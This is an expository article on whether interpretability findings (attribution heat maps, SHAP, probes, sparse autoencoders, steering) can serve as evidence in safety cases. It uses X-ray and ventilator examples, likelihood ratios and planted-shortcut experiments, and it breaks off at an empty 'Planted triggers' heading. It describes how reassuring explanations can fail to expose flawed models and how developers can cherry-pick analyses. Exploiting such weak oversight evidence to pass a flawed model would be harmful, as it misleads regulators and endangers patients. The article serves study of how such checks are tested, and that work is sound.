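# Interpretability findings as evidence in safety cases for deployed learned systems

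## What safety cases and interpretability findings are

Interpretability research studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs rather than how often they are right. Developers of medical software, automated vehicles and large language models have begun to offer interpretability findings to the people who decide whether a system may go into service. For example, a company seeking approval to sell a chest X-ray classifier might give the regulator test scores and a set of heat maps. These are coloured overlays on the X-rays, and if they are brightest over the lungs, the company might say that the model uses the right part of the image. The regulator must then decide how much the heat maps add to the test scores.

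The company's statement is an interpretability finding, a reported result about how a trained model arrives at its outputs. In many industries such a finding would go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010), written for British air traffic services, briefly defines claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the author must show to be true by reasoning, and an argument is that reasoning. Evidence consists of objects, such as records or diagrams, that immediately establish a fact if the reader believes them. A footnote adds that anything requiring an inference is a claim and needs its own argument.

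By that rule, the company's overlay is evidence only that a program gave high scores to certain pixels. "The model looks at the lungs" is already a claim, because it assumes that those scores track what the model computes. "The model looks at the right place" also assumes that somebody knows which place is right and that the films shown resemble the rest.

Suppose the classifier flags possible collapsed lungs so that a radiologist reads those films first. The top claim of its safety case might be that a given version is safe enough to order the reading queue in adult emergency departments, where a radiologist still reads every film. The argument breaks this into narrower claims. One is that the classifier misses no more than an agreed share of collapsed lungs, including in hospitals that supplied no training data. Another is that a film it fails to flag still reaches a radiologist in time.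 A third is that its score does not depend on the chest drain, a tube that doctors often insert once they have diagnosed a collapsed lung. Test results and a simulation of the queue would be evidence for most of these claims. The heat maps would be evidence about the drain, which is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in real use. A classifier that relied on it could miss untreated patients, who have no drain and most need the flag.

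In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through the example of a vehicle's road-sign detector. They divide each goal into sub-goals until they reach one that evidence can meet. They also insist that a safety claim holds only for a particular system in a particular environment. A detector that reads a sign correctly but misjudges its position could make a car brake hard on a motorway in response to a sign meant only for exiting traffic.

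A claim must also be worded precisely enough to test. The Civil Aviation Authority rejects "corruption" of radar data as too vague. It prefers to state, for example, that the probability of a position being wrong by more than 2 but less than 10 nautical miles is at most 6 in 10,000 per hour. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a comparable quantity for classifiers, the probability of misclassifying a random input, with inputs weighted by how often they occur in use. The claim "looks at the right place" doesn't specify how much of the score must come from the lungs, or in what proportion of films.

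### Who writes the case and who judges it

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aerospace, car making, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted it. The applicant writes the case and the regulator judges it. An air traffic service provider, for example, must take responsibility for its own case, even where it copies text from the Civil Aviation Authority's templates, and must hold the evidence ready for audit. Under the Authority's *CAP 670* (2019), no air traffic system enters service unless arguments and evidence are available to show that it will meet its safety targets. England's National Health Service (NHS) has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, that require an assurance case for health IT, according to *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by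 Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020). "Assurance case" is the wider term and also covers properties such as security. Medical device and vehicle regulators have their own filing rules, not all of which ask for a document called a safety case.

For AI the division of labour is less settled. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers build the case, a government body or accredited third party validate it, and a registry store the approved versions. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers because they tend to argue for safety only after finishing the model, based on tests that found nothing bad. They say an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. They warn of "paper safety", a document that only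 confirms what its writers had already decided.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system, but may no longer be one now that release schedules are tightening and AI drafts some of the documents. They add that the makers of the most capable models do not give customers a safety case for the model that they could build into the case for their own product. Interpretability findings have some appeal as a sign of understanding because they concern the workings of the system, but a company can file heat maps that nobody has thought hard about as easily as any other document.

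### How attribution works

Attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output, and developers often draw the scores as a heat map. To make a gradient map, a program calculates, for each pixel xᵢ, how much the model's output f would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter (the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ). It then colours the pixel by the size of the result. If one unit of brightness at the edge of the lung raises the collapsed-lung score by 0.02, and one unit at the shoulder raises it by 0.0001, the lung edge appears bright on the map and the shoulder appears dark.

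Gradients can be misleading when an output has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. For example, a model might add up two warning signs and cap the total at 1. When both signs are fully present, a small change in either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero even though the two signs alone produce the output. Some methods avoid this by comparing the input with a reference input, such as a blank image, instead of making small changes to it.

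SHAP, another widely used method, takes its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among the players. The inputs are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Each input i receives its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. For example, a model might use a sedation score and an oxygen setting to estimate whether a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. It outputs 0.50 with neither input, 0.80 with the sedation score alone, 0.54 with the oxygen setting alone, and 0.90 with both. The sedation score adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.36 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.33. The oxygen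 setting adds 0.04 or 0.10, so its share is 0.07. The shares add up to the full rise of 0.40. With 25 inputs there are more than 33 million combinations, so practical versions estimate the sum. They must also replace each "missing" input with something, and that choice affects the shares.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) describe a real ventilator model of this sort in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. They trained several models on intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would be ready to have the breathing tube removed within the hour. A neural network did best, scoring 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simple model whose reasoning a person can read from its coefficients, scored 0.827. They chose the network, so they needed a separate method to explain it. They used DeepLIFT, an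 attribution method that uses a reference input. Much as clinicians would expect, it ranked sedation level, oxygen fraction and ventilator mode highest and gave ethnicity, gender and age scores near zero.

That agreement between the ranking and medical opinion is encouraging, but it does not measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation can be unfaithful even if every doctor finds it plausible. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed formal measure of an explanation's quality. They add that the bright regions of an image map may not correspond to any concept that people find meaningful.

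### How feature analysis works

In feature analysis, researchers examine a model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes an input. They look for directions or units in that activity that stand for recognisable concepts, and study what these do.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's internal activity. The X-ray company could record the activity for a thousand films with a chest drain and a thousand without, and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new films, the network contains information about drains, though it may not use that information.

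A sparse autoencoder depends less on prior guesses than a probe, which finds only what its maker thought to look for. It is a second network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. It rebuilds an activity vector x as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ plus a constant vector b, so that x ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and large or numerous weights aᵢ. Researchers then name a feature by examining the inputs on which it is most active. If a feature in the X-ray model responds strongly to forty films that all contain a chest drain, "chest drain" is a reasonable label. The label is still a person's guess from examples, and the feature may also respond to pacemaker wires in films that nobody sampled.

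Researchers use steering to test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour. They add or suppress the feature and check whether the behaviour changes. Adding it means replacing the activation x with x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. If suppressing the drain feature cuts the collapsed-lung score on a film from 0.9 to 0.4, the model was relying on something in that direction. Steering gives stronger evidence for a causal claim than a probe does because the researcher intervenes on the model, but a large change can put the network into states it never enters in normal use.

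Some newer tools use a language model to describe in words the internal activity of another model, or of a copy of itself. For a model halfway through a programming task, the description might be "expects that this is a test". These descriptions are easy to read, but they are model outputs and can be wrong even when they are fluent.

### What developers use findings for

Findings of all these kinds have three main uses, and the ventilator study has an example of each.

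Developers use interpretability findings to detect faults in a model. Jia and colleagues were unsure whether to train on patients whose breathing tube had to be reinserted within 48 hours of removal. They trained one network without these patients and a second with them, picked a test patient whom only the first network judged correctly, and estimated which training records had pushed the second towards its wrong answer. Three of the fifteen most harmful records came from the reinserted patients, and more of that group's influential records did harm than good, so they left the group out. A mistaken finding does limited damage in this use, because the developer can retrain the model and check.

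Clinicians and other users may want help judging a single output. For a 78-year-old patient whom the model would have kept on the ventilator, the same team generated small changes to the record that would reverse the prediction. The smallest involved five of the 25 inputs, including a successful breathing trial. A doctor can weigh such a list against everything else they know about the patient. Nobody had yet used the model on a ward, so its value there is untested.

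A developer may also use a finding to persuade an approver that a fault is absent, as the X-ray company does with its heat maps. Safety cases use findings this way, which requires stronger evidence than debugging does. A debugging tool that catches half of all shortcuts is useful, but if it finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that no shortcut exists. The approver, unlike the developer, may also be unable to rerun the analysis.

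### Direct and supporting evidence

Direct evidence bears on a claim itself, while supporting evidence raises or lowers confidence in other evidence. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* gives an example from aviation software, where developers must determine the longest time a program can take to run. They cannot do so beyond all doubt, and the limits of their timing evidence lower confidence in the figure and in every safety claim that relies on it. A calibration record for the timing tool would be supporting evidence because it makes the measurements easier to believe but does not show how fast the program runs.

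The same heat maps can be supporting evidence for one claim and direct evidence for another. If the company claims that the X-ray classifier misses at most one collapsed lung in twenty, test results are the direct evidence. The heat maps contain no information about the miss rate, but if they are faithful, they give some reason to expect that the rate will hold in the next hospital, so they are supporting evidence. If the company claims that the score does not depend on the drain, it offers the heat maps as direct evidence. This claim rests on the heat maps being faithful, so the company needs supporting evidence of their faithfulness, such as a trial of the method on a model known to rely on drains.

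Published proposals mostly give interpretability a modest role. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes including explanations of individual outputs in the clinical safety case as "supporting validation evidence". For language models, it suggests displaying attention, the weights a network gives to different parts of a text. Jia and colleagues had already noted that researchers dispute whether attention explains anything. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies relevant to AI safety cases and made "mechanistic or interpretability evidence" one of seven families of evidence. They list six studies as using it explicitly and another four by inference, compared with about forty that explicitly use tests and other observations of behaviour. The family also includes formal proofs about subsystems, so fewer than ten of the studies may rely on interpretability itself.

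Jia and colleagues use attribution directly in their safety argument, with the DeepLIFT ranking as evidence that the ventilator model has learned a valid clinical association. They divide that claim into two parts, that the choice of method was reasonable and that clinical evidence supports the ranking. They say that explanation methods are "not sufficient in themselves" to assure safety, and that approval would often also require clinical trials. They give general reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, including its handling of saturation. Neither part of the claim is that the ranking is faithful to the particular network they trained.

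## What an interpretability finding would have to show to support a safety claim

Some failures are so rare, or depend so much on where people use the system, that no practical amount of testing can rule them out, so developers have a good reason to offer regulators evidence besides test results. An interpretability finding might provide some of that evidence, but only if several further claims about the finding are true.

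### What testing cannot establish

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a clean record so long that a system failing at rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

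The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Three hundred clean trials support a failure rate below 1 in 100, and 3 million support a rate below 1 in a million.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. By the same reasoning, one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A larger fleet would cover these distances sooner, but it would put more unproven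 cars on public roads. After a major software update, the earlier miles may no longer count.

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) treats the safety requirement as a contract in which every input that meets certain assumptions must produce an output that meets certain guarantees. Nobody can check every input, so testers estimate a failure rate from a sample. But they don't know exactly how often each situation occurs on the road, and a learned model's failures are not spread evenly over its inputs. Burton concludes that measured failure rates will typically not be enough. Developers also need evidence about the model's own weaknesses, and Burton lists introspection, such as analyzing a network's internal feature maps, as one way to get it.

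If the test films for the collapsed-lung classifier come from hospitals where nearly every diagnosed patient already has a chest drain, a classifier that relies on the drain will pass. Testing it on another 100,000 films from the same hospitals would not reveal this shortcut, but a method that reliably detected it inside the model would, even without any films of untreated patients.

Writing about medicine, Jia and colleagues point out that learned systems often have no clear specification to test against, and that clinicians may disagree about the best treatment. An explanation at least lets clinicians check whether a prediction rests on valid clinical factors.

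### Ward and Habli's argument pattern

Safety engineers reuse successful arguments as patterns, which are templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. Ward and Habli (2020) wrote one for interpretability in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), its top claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context, which consists of a time, a setting and an audience. A developer using the pattern begins by asking why the project needs interpretability.

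The rest of the argument has to show that the developer chose a suitable method and gave the right people its results in a form they could use. Ward, in *Interpretability techniques*, guidance for the University of York's assurance programme, sets out the work in five steps. For the X-ray classifier they might go like this:

1. Define how interpretable the system must be, and write this down as requirements. The approver must be able to tell whether the score depends on a chest drain.
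2. Decide which type of interpretability would meet the requirements. Heat maps explain single outputs, whereas this requirement concerns the model's behaviour on all films with drains.
3. Implement a suitable technique, which may mean choosing a simpler model.
4. Present the explanations in a format that suits the audience. An approver may learn more from a rate measured over thousands of films than from a dozen attractive overlays.
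5. Evaluate the explanations. They must suit the audience and be faithful to the process inside the system.

*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) briefly describes how Ward and Habli applied their pattern to a DeepMind system that predicts retinal disease from eye scans. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the tissues, and a second analyses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral. A clinician looking at the map sees the same input as the second network, so this part of the explanation is faithful by design. The clinician still can't see how the second network gets from the map to the referral.

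A completed pattern supports the claim that a model is interpretable enough, not that it is safe. *Ethical Assurance* quotes guidance by Hawkins and colleagues that developers should treat interpretability as a safety requirement only if they can clearly link it to safety outcomes. For the X-ray classifier, the link is that untreated patients would face delays if the score depended on the drain.

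### Where the argument can break

A chain of reasoning runs from the overlay on the screen to the claim about patients, and it has at least four links.

A heat map can support a safety claim only if the method that produced it is faithful to the model. Jia and colleagues' argument for the ventilator model had a gap on this point.

People must also read the output correctly. A bright patch at the edge of the lung might mean the classifier responds to the collapsed lung, or to the drain that enters the chest at the same spot. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, describe explanations as approximations, like scientific models, and warn that presenting them as more rigorous or complete than they are contributes to unjustified trust.

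The developer must examine enough inputs. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, distinguishes between local explanations of one decision and global explanations of the whole model's logic. A heat map is local, but "the score does not depend on the drain" is a claim about every film the classifier will meet. If the company inspects heat maps for 60 randomly chosen films with drains and the drain is dark in all of them, the rule of three shows only that it would be bright for fewer than 5% of such films, which could still be thousands a year for a product that reads 100,000 of them. If somebody picked the 60 films because they looked good, even this bound does not hold. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* proposes comparing the importance of different inputs over time after deployment, which would cover many more cases, but only once patients already depend on the system.

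Finally, the finding must be relevant to the hazard, the way the system is likely to hurt someone. A finding that a classifier ignores drains completely may be true and correctly understood, but the classifier may still miss collapsed lungs in patients who were lying down for the X-ray.

Safety engineers can classify such weaknesses using the scheme in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), which separates confidence in an argument's context, evidence and inferences. Modest doubts add up quickly. If a regulator is 90% sure of each of the four links, and the links are independent, the regulator should be only 66% sure that the whole chain holds. The paper cautions that such calculations depend on confidence values that are themselves uncertain and subjective.

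### How much a reassuring result is worth

A regulator can treat a finding as one would treat a medical test. What counts is how much more often a reassuring result appears for sound models than for flawed ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

likelihood ratio = P(reassuring result | flawed model) / P(reassuring result | sound model)

The regulator multiplies the prior odds of a flaw by the likelihood ratio to get the updated odds. A result with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it provides no evidence either way, while a result with a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence against a flaw.

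If 100 of 1,000 classifiers like the one in the application rely on a shortcut, the prior chance of a shortcut is 10%. If a reassuring heat map appears for 95% of the sound models and 70% of the flawed ones, then 855 sound models and 70 flawed ones have reassuring maps. The chance that a model with such a map is flawed is therefore 70 in 925, or 7.6%. The likelihood ratio is 0.74, so the regulator learns very little from a reassuring map.

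Now suppose the company has a better method, which passes 10% of flawed models but still 95% of sound ones. It passes 10 flawed models and the same 855 sound ones, so the chance that a passing model is flawed falls to 1.2%. The two methods might produce equally convincing pictures, so a regulator can tell them apart only by knowing how often each one passes a flawed model. Researchers can estimate that rate with planted-flaw tests, in which they apply the method to models they have given a known flaw.

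A finding can also be converted into an equivalent amount of testing. Suppose the shortcut would cause a serious miss in 1 of every 10,000 films in real use, and a sound model would never make that mistake. The weaker heat map then provides about as much evidence as 3,000 representative films without such a miss, and the stronger method about as much as 22,500. A large hospital group could easily collect 3,000 films. But if all the available films come from places where the shortcut works, clean test results have a likelihood ratio of 1 no matter how many there are, and even a mediocre finding is stronger evidence.

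These figures assume that the company ran one analysis and reported it. Suppose it tries five methods whose errors are independent and reports any pass. With the weaker methods, a flawed model gets at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The company can then produce a reassuring heat map for nearly every model, sound or flawed, so the chance of a flaw stays at about 10%. With the stronger methods, a flawed model gets at least one pass 41% of the time, and the chance of a flaw falls to 4.4%, compared with 1.2% for a single analysis.

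Running five methods can strengthen the evidence if the company reports every result. If all five of the weaker analyses were reassuring, the chance of a flaw would fall to 2.4%. The regulator therefore needs to know how many analyses the company ran and how each came out. Treating the methods as independent is generous, because methods that share a weakness will tend to pass the same flawed models.

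### Theoretical limits on explanations

The 70% and 10% figures are invented. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied what can be guaranteed about such rates for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, have both properties.

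Suppose a ventilator model has a single input, the oxygen setting. Its average output over the reference patients is 0.50, and its output for a particular patient is 0.60. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.10. A second model with the same average and the same output for this patient has the same attribution, even if a slightly higher oxygen setting would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. A doctor who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell whether increasing the oxygen setting would raise or lower the output.

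Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this. Sensitivity is the rate at which a test detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which it reports the behaviour absent when it is absent. For any rule that infers a model's behaviour around an input from these attributions alone, the guaranteed sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. Flipping a coin does equally well. In the terms of the shortcut example, the attributions do not guarantee a likelihood ratio better than 1.

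The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Plain gradients are not complete, as the saturation problem shows, so the theorem does not cover them. They correctly describe tiny changes to an input but may be useless for larger ones.
- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model can bend one way near the input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks can do this, but a linear model cannot.
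- The person judging sees the attributions and nothing else. Someone who can run the model can change the oxygen setting and watch the score, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries of this kind once the question is clear.
- The guarantee concerns the worst case. A method might still do well on the networks that developers actually train, but they would need experiments to show it.

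The last two assumptions matter most for a safety case. An approver with access to the model can avoid the theorem's limits by testing the model directly, but one who has only heat maps needs evidence that the method works on models of the same kind.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm that a network has learned. Some researchers first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret it. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for places where its steps might be carried out. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept them small enough to search through the possible explanations systematically.

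*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* found that several explanations could meet the usual criteria. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could match the internal activity of the same network.

A network that raises an alarm when exactly one of two sensors is on can be described as checking that "either sensor is on, but not both" or that "the first is on and the second is off, or the reverse". The two descriptions agree on all four combinations of inputs but involve different intermediate steps. A developer who claims to have found the step that prevents false alarms may therefore be giving only one of several accounts that pass the same checks. If developers are free to choose among these accounts, they may give the regulator the most reassuring one.

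This result comes from small networks and particular criteria, so it does not prove that every large network has many incompatible explanations, and stricter criteria might eliminate some of them. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That view suits some safety claims well. If every surviving account of the alarm network implies that it stays silent when both sensors are off, the developer can claim this without choosing between them, whereas a claim that depends on one account is much weaker.

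Barrett and colleagues suggest requiring a developer to show that the simplifications in a safety case are "true enough for the decision in hand". By that standard, a rough account of the X-ray classifier may be good enough for deciding which films to test next, but not for deciding to remove the radiologist who reads every film.

### The argument for models that people can read

Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by not using opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. If a simpler model agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the original on the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are. Heat maps also fail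 to show how a network uses the parts of the input they highlight.

Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin expects such cases to be common when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Many models often fit the same data almost equally well, and there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple.

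Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, show what a regulator could gain. They compare a model f with a reference model f₀ that experts already regard as safe, such as an established score for stroke risk, and look for the input on which the two disagree most:

maximum deviation = max D(f(x), f₀(x)), over all x in C

D measures the disagreement, and C is meant to contain every input the model might receive, including unlikely ones such as a body temperature of 27°C. A decision tree sorts inputs into a limited number of groups, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same output. If the new tree has 20 leaves and the reference tree has 10, comparing at most 200 pairs of leaves will find the exact worst case. The calculation is also exact and efficient for additive models, which sum a separate function of each input. For neural networks,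 Wei and colleagues offer only general search methods and leave better ones to later research.

This addresses coverage much better than 60 heat maps do, because the result holds for all of C rather than a sample. But it does not establish whether the model is safe. Wei and colleagues stress that two models may disagree because the new one has learned something useful, so they treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate.

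There are good replies to Rudin. In the ventilator study, accuracy and readability did conflict, because the neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression. Rudin could answer that a better readable model might have closed the gap. Jia and colleagues themselves accept that developers should prefer a readable model if it performs about as well. They also point out that a nominally readable model can become hard to understand when it has too many inputs. Few regulators could explain what a decision tree with 5,000 leaves does, even though they could inspect it.

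Images and language are harder still, because a single pixel or fragment of a word means little alone. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with typical examples from its training data and adds up the similarities. A radiologist can follow that reasoning, but another part of the network computes the similarities, and it may rate two parts as similar when the radiologist would not. There is no comparably simple substitute for a large language model.

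Even a perfectly readable model removes only some doubts. Its formula describes the model faithfully because it is the model, but somebody still has to recognise that a harmless-looking input stands for a chest drain and see why that endangers patients. Rudin's argument is strongest for systems with a modest number of meaningful inputs. A developer who chooses an opaque model for such a system should have to show what patients or other users gain from that choice.

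### Why a fault is easier to show than its absence

Some convincing cases are enough to show that a classifier relies on chest drains, but showing that it relies on no shortcut means ruling out every cue in every film, including cues that nobody has thought of. If there are 20 possible shortcuts and careful work has reduced the chance that the classifier relies on each one to 1%, there is still an 18% chance that it relies on at least one, assuming the shortcuts are independent.

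The weaker heat map also gives stronger evidence when it flags a model than when it doesn't. It flags 30 of the 100 flawed models and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so a flag raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 40%, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to 7.6%.

A heat map that suggests a fault is also easier to follow up than a reassuring one, because it gives the company something more definite to check. The company can digitally remove the drain from a film and run the classifier again. If the score drops sharply, and removing a similar patch elsewhere makes no difference, the company has good evidence of a fault whether or not the original heat map was faithful.

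A developer can make a negative claim easier to support by narrowing it. For example, the company might claim that removing the drain changes the score by less than 0.05 in at least 99% of films that contain one. By the rule of three, if 300 randomly chosen films with drains all stayed within that limit, they would support the claim with 95% confidence. The edited films would have to look realistic, and the result would not cover pacemaker wires. But the evidence would come from an experiment that the regulator could repeat, and the interpretability finding would serve only as the company's reason for testing the drain.

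## Experiments that test attribution methods against known flaws

Researchers need models with known flaws to estimate how often a heat map would reassure a regulator about a flawed model. They create such models by randomizing a trained network's weights or by altering the images a network is trained on. Medical researchers have also compared heat maps with radiologists' markings, but this measures how well the heat maps match expert judgment, not how often they hide a model's flaws.

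### Scrambling the network

A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain everything it has learned, so a heat map of what it has learned should change when the weights do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on several image classifiers. They replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the originals.

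Randomizing the network's weights greatly changed plain gradient maps and maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the activity in the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, soon bore no relation to the originals, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map when much of the network was random. An edge detector, a program that traces outlines, produces strikingly similar images without using a model.

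The team also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it learns nothing about how a digit's shape relates to its name and does no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit.

Failing this test is a serious problem, because a method that produces the same map for a trained network and a random one is unlikely to produce different maps for a classifier that uses the chest drain and one that doesn't. Passing is much less informative, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what the network uses.

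The result also depends on the network and the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backprop passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. It also passed in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which ran the test on networks that detect collapsed lungs and pneumonia in chest X-rays. Integrated gradients failed on both tasks. Researchers still use the test to check new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But because results vary, a company would have to run the test on its own classifier rather than rely on a pass reported for another.

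### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images distinguished empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The team ran 15 attribution methods on 190 images and compared each attribution map with an ideal one, bright on the background and dark on the animal. They measured the match by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient target, which allowed for the way each method shades a background with no animal in it.

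The maps worked less well when people used them to judge classifiers. Fifty-four participants acted as quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. With plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps of the flawed network did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected a network trained on wrong labels much more firmly, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. Relying on a shortcut does not cause such visible errors as long as the test images contain the shortcut.

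This flaw was easy to spot because the background filled the picture and people already know that a dog classifier should use the dog. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the task harder in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs, and marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed only if adding the mark to a clean image switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if each of the marks did so less than 10% of the time.

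The experiment included both a network that uses the tag and one that ignores it, which made it possible to measure false alarms. The table gives the average similarity between each method's map of a tagged image and a map that highlights only the tag. A useful method would score high for the first network and low for the second.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dog photos, network uses tag | Dog photos, network ignores tag |
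|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it than when the network relied on it. A bright tag on the map was therefore almost no evidence that the network used the tag (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The two cases were easier to tell apart on the hand X-rays, especially with integrated gradients. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

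A developer who does not suspect the tag may have only clean images to inspect. On clean hand X-rays, the maps from flawed and sound networks differed, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. But this would not help the developer much in practice, because the developer has no sound network for comparison and maps from two sound networks can also differ. When Arun's team trained the same collapsed-lung network twice, the two sets of SmoothGrad maps had a similarity of only 0.18.

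Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. Only some participants knew about the possible shortcuts. Those who saw no explanations gave the flawed network a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3, whether or not they knew about the shortcuts, so the maps created some doubt but did not lead people to reject the network. The only group to give it a 2 knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has defined with example images. TCAV users therefore have to suspect a particular shortcut before they can test for it.

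Other researchers are more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective. The choice of method also matters. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) tested another network with a planted shortcut and found that a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients did better than the plain version on tests of faithfulness.

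### Planted triggers

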